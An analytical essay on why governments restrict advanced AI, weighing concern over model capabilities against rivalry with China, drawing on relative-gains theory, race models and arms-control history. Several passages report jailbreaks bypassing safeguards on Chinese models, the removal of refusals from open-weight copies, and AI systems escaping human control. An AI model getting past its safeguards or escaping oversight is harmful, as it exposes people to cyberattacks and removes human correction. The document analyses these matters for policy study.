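# Why states restrict advanced AI: what models can do, or who is ahead

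## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Governments restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting sales of the computer chips it needs and by pressing companies to delay or narrow the release of powerful systems. Some have also begun to discuss common rules with other states. Officials defend these measures by saying that a system is dangerous whoever has it, or that a rival country must not catch up or pull ahead. Both reasons can support the same measure, and one speech often contains both, but they support different choices when a government has to decide whether to cooperate with its rival.

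An **absolute concern** is worry about what a technology can do, no matter who has it. For example, a government may want nobody, including its own companies, to release a model that will carry out cyberattacks for any user who asks. A **relative concern** is worry about one's position compared with a rival's. A government acts on this concern when it refuses to sell AI chips to a rival, even for harmless work, because the sale would strengthen the rival's AI industry.

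Absolute and relative concerns can be hard to tell apart, because the danger of a technology can depend on who has it. Suppose a government fears that a foreign company guards its models poorly. The concern is still absolute if the government would object just as much to equally poor security at an allied or domestic company, and relative if the objection would disappear in those cases.

### Models, chips and controls

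A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A **frontier model** is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on servers they control and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

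An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer gives up those powers over every downloaded copy, and a user with modest resources can retrain it to remove its built-in refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models with the House select committee on China, pointed out that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This makes copies far harder to trace than foreign equipment on a cell tower.

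AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, and serving it to customers takes more. Few companies can make the best chips, and customs officers can stop physical shipments at a border, so chips are well suited to an **export control**, a legal limit on giving goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The United States controls exports of its most capable AI chips when the buyer is Chinese.

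**Dual-use** technology has both civilian and military uses. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The same model can also build exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to break into a system.

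Any agreement about such a technology raises the problem of **verification**, or checking that the other parties keep to it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for nuclear material. In AI, a data centre full of chips is easier to check than a copy of a model's weights, because the data centre is large and draws a great deal of power, while the weights fit on a few portable drives.

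### The dangers governments cite most

Cyberattacks are the danger with the most evidence in 2026. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to the Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In September and October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, linked the attacks to an open-source tool from China that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

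Governments also fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon by supplying practical know-how that once took years in a laboratory to acquire. Their third fear is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The prospect of AI systems that improve their successors with little human help has increased that fear.

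These dangers involve rivalry between states to different degrees. A state can aim a cyberattack at an enemy and benefit from it, so the same government may want the capability for itself and fear others having it. A pathogen can spread back to the country that released it. An AI system that escapes control threatens its builder first, so the absolute concern is least mixed with rivalry in that case.

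### What is available elsewhere, and how far behind China is

Policy debates often also consider what people can already get or do without the restricted thing. **Foreign availability** means that the thing, or an equivalent, is available from another country. **Marginal risk** is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. Both bear on whether a restriction will achieve its aim, which comes from the absolute or the relative concern. If anyone can download an equally capable model from China, keeping an American model off the market stops few attackers and does little to hold China back.

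The answer is seldom a plain yes or no. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds without using it, which suggests a small marginal risk. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, suggests a larger one. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, although American companies had reached similar capabilities earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai itself had held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because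 the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That is an absolute concern on the Chinese side, though a company acted on it rather than the state.

How much is available abroad depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In late 2026 the frontier is still American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described it as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies releasing competitive models behind them. Testers usually state the gap as a lag, meaning the number of months between a Chinese model's release and that of the American model that performed about as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

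Government testers got similar numbers in 2026. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June, and CAISI judged it similar overall to an American model from December 2025 and, in cyber skills, to one from February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has shrunk, at least on cyber tasks.

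A single impressive release can mislead in either direction. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a flagship until the month before, in a popular chatbot ranking. Axios ran the story as *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the joint tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed Kimi K3 behind the best American models on cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required building an exploit for a known flaw, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20.

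GLM-5.3 came closer. The House Homeland Security Committee cited Anthropic's finding that it could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous for general release. The committee's chairman and his co-author concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Yet Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a six-month lag may be roughly right and still offer little safety if anyone can then download the capability and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

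Other estimates vary more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure measures a difference in scores, not time, and a small difference can take months to close. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag of up to nine months. Most measurements fall between four and eight months, but testers can compare only the models they have access to, and companies in either country may be keeping better ones private.

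### One argument with both concerns in it

A gap of this size worries people for both kinds of reason, and the fullest statement of the combined case is Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026). It describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the two sides are roughly level. Anthropic wants the first, and asks for tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that train their models on outputs harvested from American ones, and a push to sell American AI abroad.

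Part of the case is plainly relative. Anthropic expects AI to shape the military balance, and observes that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Another part is absolute and concerns safety. Anthropic writes that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic's fear of automated repression inside China doesn't fit neatly into either category. It concerns the character of the government that holds the technology, but the remedy is to keep China behind, as it is for a relative concern.

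A causal claim connects the parts. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make safety rules for fear of falling behind. A long lead, on this view, would allow time for caution. Anthropic also supports safety talks with China and expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

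*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, accepts that frontier AI may bring catastrophic misuse and that democracies need a serious strategy for securing it. But it objects that Anthropic's framing too often "collapses two different claims into one": that advanced AI needs strong safety governance, and that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. Combining these claims is self-defeating. The more convincingly American companies describe AI as a potential catastrophe, the stronger the case for American controls on China becomes, and the more reason Beijing has to treat those companies as part of a national-security project. Reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks can only have reinforced that view. Chinese officials may then see every safety standard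 as a tool of exclusion, and both governments form closer ties with their labs.

Anthropic has a fair answer to the charge of confusion, because someone who cares only about safety could want a lead for the reason it gives. Its argument is weaker on whether the leader would use its lead to be cautious. Three American companies are racing each other at the frontier, and they would keep racing if China were two years behind. Anthropic also sells what it wants the world to buy instead of Chinese models. The critic has to explain why Beijing would bargain seriously while it is catching up anyway. The practical disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric suggests, since the Cairo Review essay accepts that the United States can compete fiercely, protect its lead and restrict particular transfers. The essay calls for including China now in a forum on specific dangers, with an agenda that includes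 notice before the release of high-risk models and a channel for crises. Anthropic would rather build up the advantage first.

The choice between these courses depends on which concern actually motivates governments. Criminals with a capable hacking model can rob banks in Shanghai as well as in Chicago, so rivals have a reason to agree to keep such models out of criminals' hands, whichever country gains more. Competition for the lead makes agreement harder, because a freeze at present levels would lock China into second place and an arrangement that let China catch up would end the United States' lead. The Cairo Review essay predicts that talks will stall over this problem, with Washington insisting that governance must not become technology transfer and Beijing insisting that safety must not become containment.

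A government's public statements will not settle which concern is stronger, because it can sincerely hold both and has reasons to emphasize the more respectable one. The restriction is better evidence: what triggers it, whom it targets, where its limits are set, how it treats technology available from other countries, what would lift it, and what terms it offers a rival.

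## What each explanation predicts about cooperation

A restriction can be evidence of a government's motive only where the two concerns would have led it to act differently. Scholars of international relations worked out many of those differences in the 1980s and 1990s while studying trade and arms control. They argued about **relative gains** (how much one side gains from an agreement compared with the other) and about when a state would reject a beneficial deal because its partner would gain more.

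### A formula for the gap

The theorist Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its classic form in 1979. He wrote that insecure states that could gain by cooperating have to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain is split two to one, the state with the larger share may use its extra gain to damage or destroy the other. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this argument against the liberal institutionalists, who expected international institutions to help self-interested states work together. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they all fear that an agreement will strengthen someone else more than it strengthens them, though he did not think that every state wants to be first.

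He put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state itself gains from an agreement, W is what its rival gains, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. The state signs if U is above zero and refuses if U is below. Only the state's own gain matters when k is zero, but each unit the rival gains lowers U when k is above zero.

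Suppose a pact would give a state 3 units of benefit and its rival 5. Then U = 3 − 2k, and the state refuses if k exceeds 1.5. If the pact also spares each side an expected loss of 5, say from an accident that neither could contain, the gains become 8 and 10. The gap is still 2, but U is now 8 − 2k, so the state signs unless k exceeds 4. A state with k between 1.5 and 4 would therefore change its decision and sign, even though it is as wary of its rival as before.

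This depends on the danger falling evenly. If the accident would cost the rival 9 and the state only 5, the pact gains the state 8 and the rival 14. The gap grows to 6, and the state refuses once k passes about 1.3. The state is harder to satisfy than it would be without the risk of an accident, because the pact spares its rival the larger loss. If the state stood to lose 7 and the rival 5, both would gain 10, and the state would sign whatever the value of k. So rivals should cooperate more easily over a contagious pathogen than over hacking tools, at least if one of them has much better-defended networks than the other.

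The example measures gains against what would happen without a pact, but Grieco was less careful about this baseline. He held that a state will decline to cooperate if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when that means giving up large absolute gains. Lieshout (1992) objected in *Neo-institutional realism* that this rule ignores what happens if the state doesn't cooperate. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance and still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Lieshout also found that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his verbal claim. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state cooperates even though the gap of 35 is larger than its own gain.

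Governments can also shrink the gap with payments. Grieco's examples include Nordek, a trade arrangement that the Nordic countries negotiated between 1968 and 1970. Norway found it more attractive partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. Such a payment brings W closer to V without changing k.

### What makes a state mind the gap

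Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. Other scholars expected relative gains to matter only in security relations, or only where states compete for something like status, which a state can have only by outranking another.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) models states whose preferences stay the same while their circumstances change, above all how much they would lose by using force. If a state could use its extra gains to attack without losing much, its partner has to watch the gap. If they would lose too much in a war, the same two states can accept their gains and ignore the gap. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes from Powell's work that we need to explain how much a state cares about relative gains. Two countries that can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons have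 less to fear from a gap in AI than they would if AI could disarm one of them. People who agree about China may therefore disagree about selling it chips because they expect AI to affect deterrence differently.

The same essay argues more broadly, from a bargaining view of politics, that states fighting over something are dividing it, like two people splitting a dollar, so every gain must be relative. That is true of a border or of first place in AI, but both sides gain when they avoid an epidemic, so the distinction between the two concerns remains useful here.

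The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that a concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among more than two. A state that turns down a good deal with one rival may fall behind all the others that accept such deals. Snidal allowed that the problem could still shape cooperation when the central actors are few, and frontier AI, with its leading developers in two countries, is close to that case. Neither reply persuaded Grieco. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, his exchange with Powell and Snidal, he complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to gaps in gains.

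Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how even nervous states can cooperate. The dilemma is that steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. It eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States can then arm for defence without alarming each other, and agree to limit weapons that are mainly useful for attack. With AI, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart. The search that found thousands of vulnerabilities for Mythos Preview's partners to repair would serve an attacker equally well, and an outsider cannot see which use the owner intends.

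Suspicion can also reinforce itself. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled states that are unsure whether others want their territory. They arm to deter an attack, but spending on arms makes the status quo worth less to them. Each state then has less to lose from upsetting it, which worries its neighbours and gives them more reason to arm, so the gap can matter more even if no state's aims change.

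Some of the sensitivity may come from voters. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Mutz and Kim ran a survey experiment on the American population that varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans, people in the partner country, or both. Respondents tended to choose the policy that was best for Americans over the one that produced the largest total gain. That preference is consistent with a k of zero in Grieco's terms, because it only requires giving no weight to foreigners' gains. But some respondents who saw the two countries as competitors went further and preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt the partner to one that helped both. *How Much Is One American Worth* reports two later experiments, on representative samples of Americans and Canadians, that also examined how much people discount foreign jobs when they see trade as a competition.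 These experiments concerned jobs, and governments don't simply copy public opinion on security, but the results suggest that a politician who describes AI as a race may be raising the audience's k.

With AI, concern about what models can do and concern about who is ahead may well grow together. A chatbot that writes poetry threatens no one, and a six-month lead in it is worth little. A system that can break into power grids is dangerous if used carelessly, and a six-month lead in it could decide a war. If Powell is right that a gap matters when one side can exploit it, then k should rise with the absolute level of the capability. In the invented example, the shared danger raised the highest k at which the state would sign from 1.5 to 4. If the same advance in technology raises the state's actual k from 1 to 3, the state still signs. If it raises k from 1 to 5, the state refuses, although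 the danger is greater than before and both governments know it. A more frightening technology therefore doesn't by itself make an agreement more likely, and governments may sincerely fear a technology even when they fail to agree on restricting it.

### Why a shared danger may still not be enough

Cooperation can also fail without rivalry. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed this in an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 to give to the group, and every chip given paid each member €0.05. If the group gave too few, each member lost a larger sum. Before choosing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not tell them that the game was about climate change.

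Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, or 15 each. Eight of ten groups reached that target when they knew that falling short would lose them €15, and all ten did when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. None of these 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew its size. They gave about 77 to 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150 in the groups that knew the threshold.

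The incentives explain the collapse. A player who gives 15 chips when the threshold is known spends €6. If the group is exactly on target, withholding the five expensive chips saves €5 but causes a loss of €15, so each player does better by giving the full share. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the ordinary €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the ten players together, so everyone would be better off if all paid, but no one has a reason to pay alone because the buyer gets back only €0.20.

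Narrowing the range of possible thresholds helps only when the range becomes very narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied its width. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40 percent did when it lay between 145 and 155. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a longer game, in which 240 people in groups of six made choices over ten rounds. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent with a known threshold and 42 percent with an uncertain one. It was 61 percent when groups facing an uncertain threshold got a precise warning halfway through, though with ten groups per condition that improvement was not statistically reliable. A vaguer warning did not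 help.

These players cared about their own money and had no quarrel with one another, so the experiments isolate the absolute concern. Students playing for small sums are very different from governments. Still, the result bears on AI because nobody knows at what capability a system would escape human control, or how many capable hacking models it would take to bring down a country's banks. Governments that agree on the danger may each do too little about it. A test with a clear pass mark, such as whether a model can build a complete exploit unaided, could give them something closer to a known threshold, if they believed the danger began when a model passed it.

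### Models of an AI race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models AI competition as a race in which competitors can gain speed by giving up safety, and one competitor's accident harms everyone. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Information about rivals can lower or raise the danger, because competitors who learn that they are far apart can be careful, while those who learn that they are close have a reason to give up safety for speed. By that logic, a public test that puts a Chinese model only a few months behind could make developers in both countries less cautious, even though it also alerts them to what the model can do.

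*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Many who favour such a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In one standard version of that game, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose more than if they had cooperated.

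Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a different game, a trust dilemma. In their illustration, if both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to, since 10 is better than 2, and race only if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

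The argument is that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption makes the race dangerous. A technology that could overpower every army would be just as powerful if its makers lost control of it. To give such an advantage, it would also have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw it coming might attack to stop it, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power over their own country. On this view, the people who most fear losing the race have the strongest reason to end it.

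How much trust this takes depends on the payoffs. With those above, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The structure of the game does stay the same, but mild preferences require much more trust. Their other example shows that trust has to bring the risk of holding back below the risk of building. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If inspections cut that 20 percent to 5, it would stop, even though the risk of losing control would still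 be 10 percent.

The argument is weakest for the governments it most needs to persuade. A government that thinks it can control the technology, and that a rival will not dare attack, will see something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI, which would make it easier to inspect. That separation may not hold, because the hacking abilities of 2026 arrived in general-purpose models from commercial companies. Repeated play is the usual way to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it works only if there is a next round. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes, a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

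If one state is pulling far ahead, frightened rivals may start a preventive war, attacking now to avoid a worse position later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could prevent this by making credible commitments not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, though it doesn't call this the best option. Such commitments are hard to make credible because US incentives and intentions could change. Once AI has transformed the economy and the military balance, the United States may have much less to lose by breaking a promise than it does today. A new government might also want different things, or the same people might be corrupted by their power. Patell and Guest conclude that commitment is hard if rivals are certain that the United States will gain such an advantage, but easier if they doubt that the advantage is possible, or lasting,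 or that the United States would use it against them. In that case, some extra reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

### Why stated reasons prove little

Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. A peaceful state would make the same promises, so to tell the two apart, other states would need to see a step that an aggressor would be unwilling to take, such as giving up the means of attack.

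Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved in much the same way. When the threshold was known, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, about four in five gave less. The uncertainty changed whether keeping the pledge was in the players' interest, not how honest they were by temperament. Governments face similar temptations and have more audiences. Officials worried about safety may talk about beating China to win votes in the legislature, and officials who want to hold China back may talk about safety to win over allies.

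A restriction is stronger evidence that a government means its stated reason when the government gives something up to impose it, as when it stops its own companies from selling a profitable product or its own army from having a weapon it wants. A ban on a rival's product that no one at home wanted to buy is much weaker evidence.

### The six tests

The models lead to six questions about any restriction, and the two concerns in their pure forms give different answers to each.

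| Test | Absolute concern predicts | Relative concern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** what set it off? | A shown hazard, such as an accident, an attack or an alarming test result | A change in the gap, such as a rival's advance |
| **Target:** whom does it bind? | Everyone, including domestic companies and allies | Rivals, and those who might supply them |
| **Line:** where is the limit? | At a fixed level of danger | At a distance behind the frontier, moving as the frontier moves |
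| **Foreign availability:** what if others sell it? | Seek a wider pact that brings the other suppliers in | Relax, because the limit no longer holds the rival back |
| **Condition:** when will the government restrain itself? | Unilaterally, if its own possession is dangerous | Only if the rival does too, and on good terms |
| **Terms:** what does it offer a rival? | An equal ban | Ratios or exemptions that protect its position |

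A single event can raise both concerns, as when a rival releases a dangerous model. How the government responded when a domestic company or an ally reached the same capability can help show which concern led it to act. If it did nothing until a rival reached that capability, concern about who is ahead is the more likely trigger.

Export controls are designed to apply to foreigners, so a control on China alone doesn't by itself show that the government is unconcerned about the same technology at home. Better evidence is whether a matching domestic rule exists or officials tried to make one. Exemptions for allies fit a concern about who is ahead, unless those allies have shown that they guard the technology better.

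The direction in which a government moves its export limit is better evidence of its motive than the fact that the limit moves. A government that wants to keep a rival two generations behind will allow more advanced exports each time its own industry advances. A government worried about a particular danger might have to tighten its limit instead. As programmers learn to do more with the same hardware, a dangerous capability needs fewer chips, so a limit on chips would have to fall over time to keep the danger constant. That government may also have good reasons to loosen its limit, for example when defenders have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit.

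If a rival can get comparable technology from other countries, a government concerned about who is ahead has little reason to keep hurting its own exporters. It may first press the other suppliers to join the restriction, so seeking partners is consistent with either explanation. The explanations differ on whether the government would want the rival to join. A government that fears a pathogen wants every laboratory covered, above all the rival's, while one that fears the rival wants a coalition of everyone else. A government concerned about what models can do may also give up its restrictions once its own exports add almost no risk and a wider agreement is out of reach.

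The condition test is the easiest to misread. A government that will hold back only if its rival does need not care about relative gains, because in a trust dilemma a state with purely absolute concerns also waits for assurance that the other side will hold back. A demand for something beyond reciprocity, such as securing a lead before talks begin, is the sign of a relative concern. Unilateral restraint fits an absolute concern best, but the kind that Patell and Guest discuss could also appeal to a state that is well ahead and wants to avoid being attacked.

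The effect of an agreement's terms also depends on where each side starts. An equal ban on a weapon that only one side can build affects the two sides unequally. The clearest relative terms are fixed ratios, such as those in the naval powers' 1922 treaty. **Parity**, or rough equality between rivals in the capability at issue, lies between a ban and a ratio. Grieco's defensive positionalists could accept it, since a gap of zero doesn't reduce their utility, whatever their k. But parity at a high level leaves both sides with a lot of the dangerous capability. If two governments bargain hard over equal numbers and show little interest in lower ones, they are mostly worried about who is ahead.

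## Naval and nuclear arms treaties, 1922 to 1972

The great powers negotiated limits on battleships and later on nuclear weapons. A battleship was dangerous to a state only if a rival owned it, so the naval negotiations were almost entirely about who was ahead. Nuclear weapons also worried the governments that owned them, because tests could poison their own citizens and a war could destroy both sides. The nuclear treaties therefore reflect more concern about what the weapons could do, alongside concern about who was ahead.

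### A limit by ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing at great expense to build capital ships, the largest warships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. All five agreed to abandon their building programmes and build only replacements for old ships, up to a ceiling on total tonnage. The official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1924), puts the ceiling at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan (60% of the American total), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. France had wanted 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan, but accepted less partly in return for concessions on cruisers and submarines.

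Japan had good reasons to accept less than equality. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, believed that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him describing the agreement as "a treaty to restrict the other parties." A ratio of ten to six was worse for Japan than equality but better than the race it expected to lose, which illustrates Lieshout's point about baselines.

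In exchange for the ratio, the United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia, so each side gained an advantage in something it valued.

The bargain lasted as long as Japan's leaders saw it that way. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio, and by the mid-1930s they had the upper hand. Japan demanded parity, the United States and Britain refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. American industry could still outbuild Japan's, so Katō's calculation was as sound as before. But Japan's new leaders cared more about rank (a higher k, in Grieco's terms) and less about what a race would cost.

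### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority with powers of inspection would control atomic energy everywhere, and no state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each after a further step towards international control.

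The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a counterproposal, and Moscow insisted that a ban on the bomb come first. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the American plan a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. The Soviets objected that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use that monopoly to coerce others into accepting its plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

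This objection had merit. Baruch's stages would end with nobody having a bomb, but before then the Soviet Union would have to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the United States was still armed. Even afterwards, the Americans would know how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. The Soviet order had the opposite fault, because the United States would have to disarm before it could check that no one else was arming. Two states that prefer the same outcome may still fail to reach it if every way of getting there leaves one of them vulnerable for a few years.

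Joseph Stalin probably did not prefer that outcome. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and Molotov worked to improve their public position during the autumn of 1946. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then proposed adding inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and Stalin agreed. On 31 December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that President Truman would not give up the American one.

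### The test ban and what it left open

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive material that winds carry across borders. One product, strontium-90, behaves in the body much like calcium, so growing bones and teeth absorb it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Baby Tooth Survey found markedly more strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing began. Governments that tested in the atmosphere were therefore contaminating children in their own countries as well as in enemy countries.

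The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union answered that danger on 5 August 1963 with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Tests in the open air could be detected without inspectors, but the three governments could not agree on how to check a ban on underground tests, so they left those legal. According to a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American experts thought that seismic signals alone could not distinguish many underground explosions from earthquakes, so they wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year. Soviet officials held that each country's own instruments were enough. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three inspections a year would do and that more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

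Supporters in Washington also argued that a ban would let the United States keep its technological lead over the Soviet Union, as well as reduce the dangers of proliferation and a continuing arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, summarized this argument in a 1963 memorandum to the defence secretary, though they were themselves wary of any ban without effective verification. In the Senate debate included in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator reported that the executive branch intended to maintain American superiority through intensive underground testing.

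The governments that signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty got roughly what they expected. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, suggest that it was a major success for global public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. The Nuclear Museum cites the State Department's judgment that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes agrees that it did little to limit the superpowers' race, but adds that it slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. The governments gave up atmospheric tests, which harmed everyone, but kept testing underground, which helped them compete. This is good evidence that they feared fallout, but weak evidence that they feared each other's bombs enough to stop improving their own.

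### A treaty for those already armed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their weapons and bars every other member from acquiring any. The states without weapons accept international inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

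More nuclear states would mean more chances of accident, theft and war, whichever states had the weapons, so Washington and Moscow shared an interest in stopping the spread. They also shared an interest in remaining the two dominant powers. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers feared new challenges to their dominance would make war more likely, and that arms control was one tool for containing those challenges. Much like Anthropic's case for an American lead in AI, this argument joins the absolute and relative concerns by holding that one's own side being ahead keeps everyone safe.

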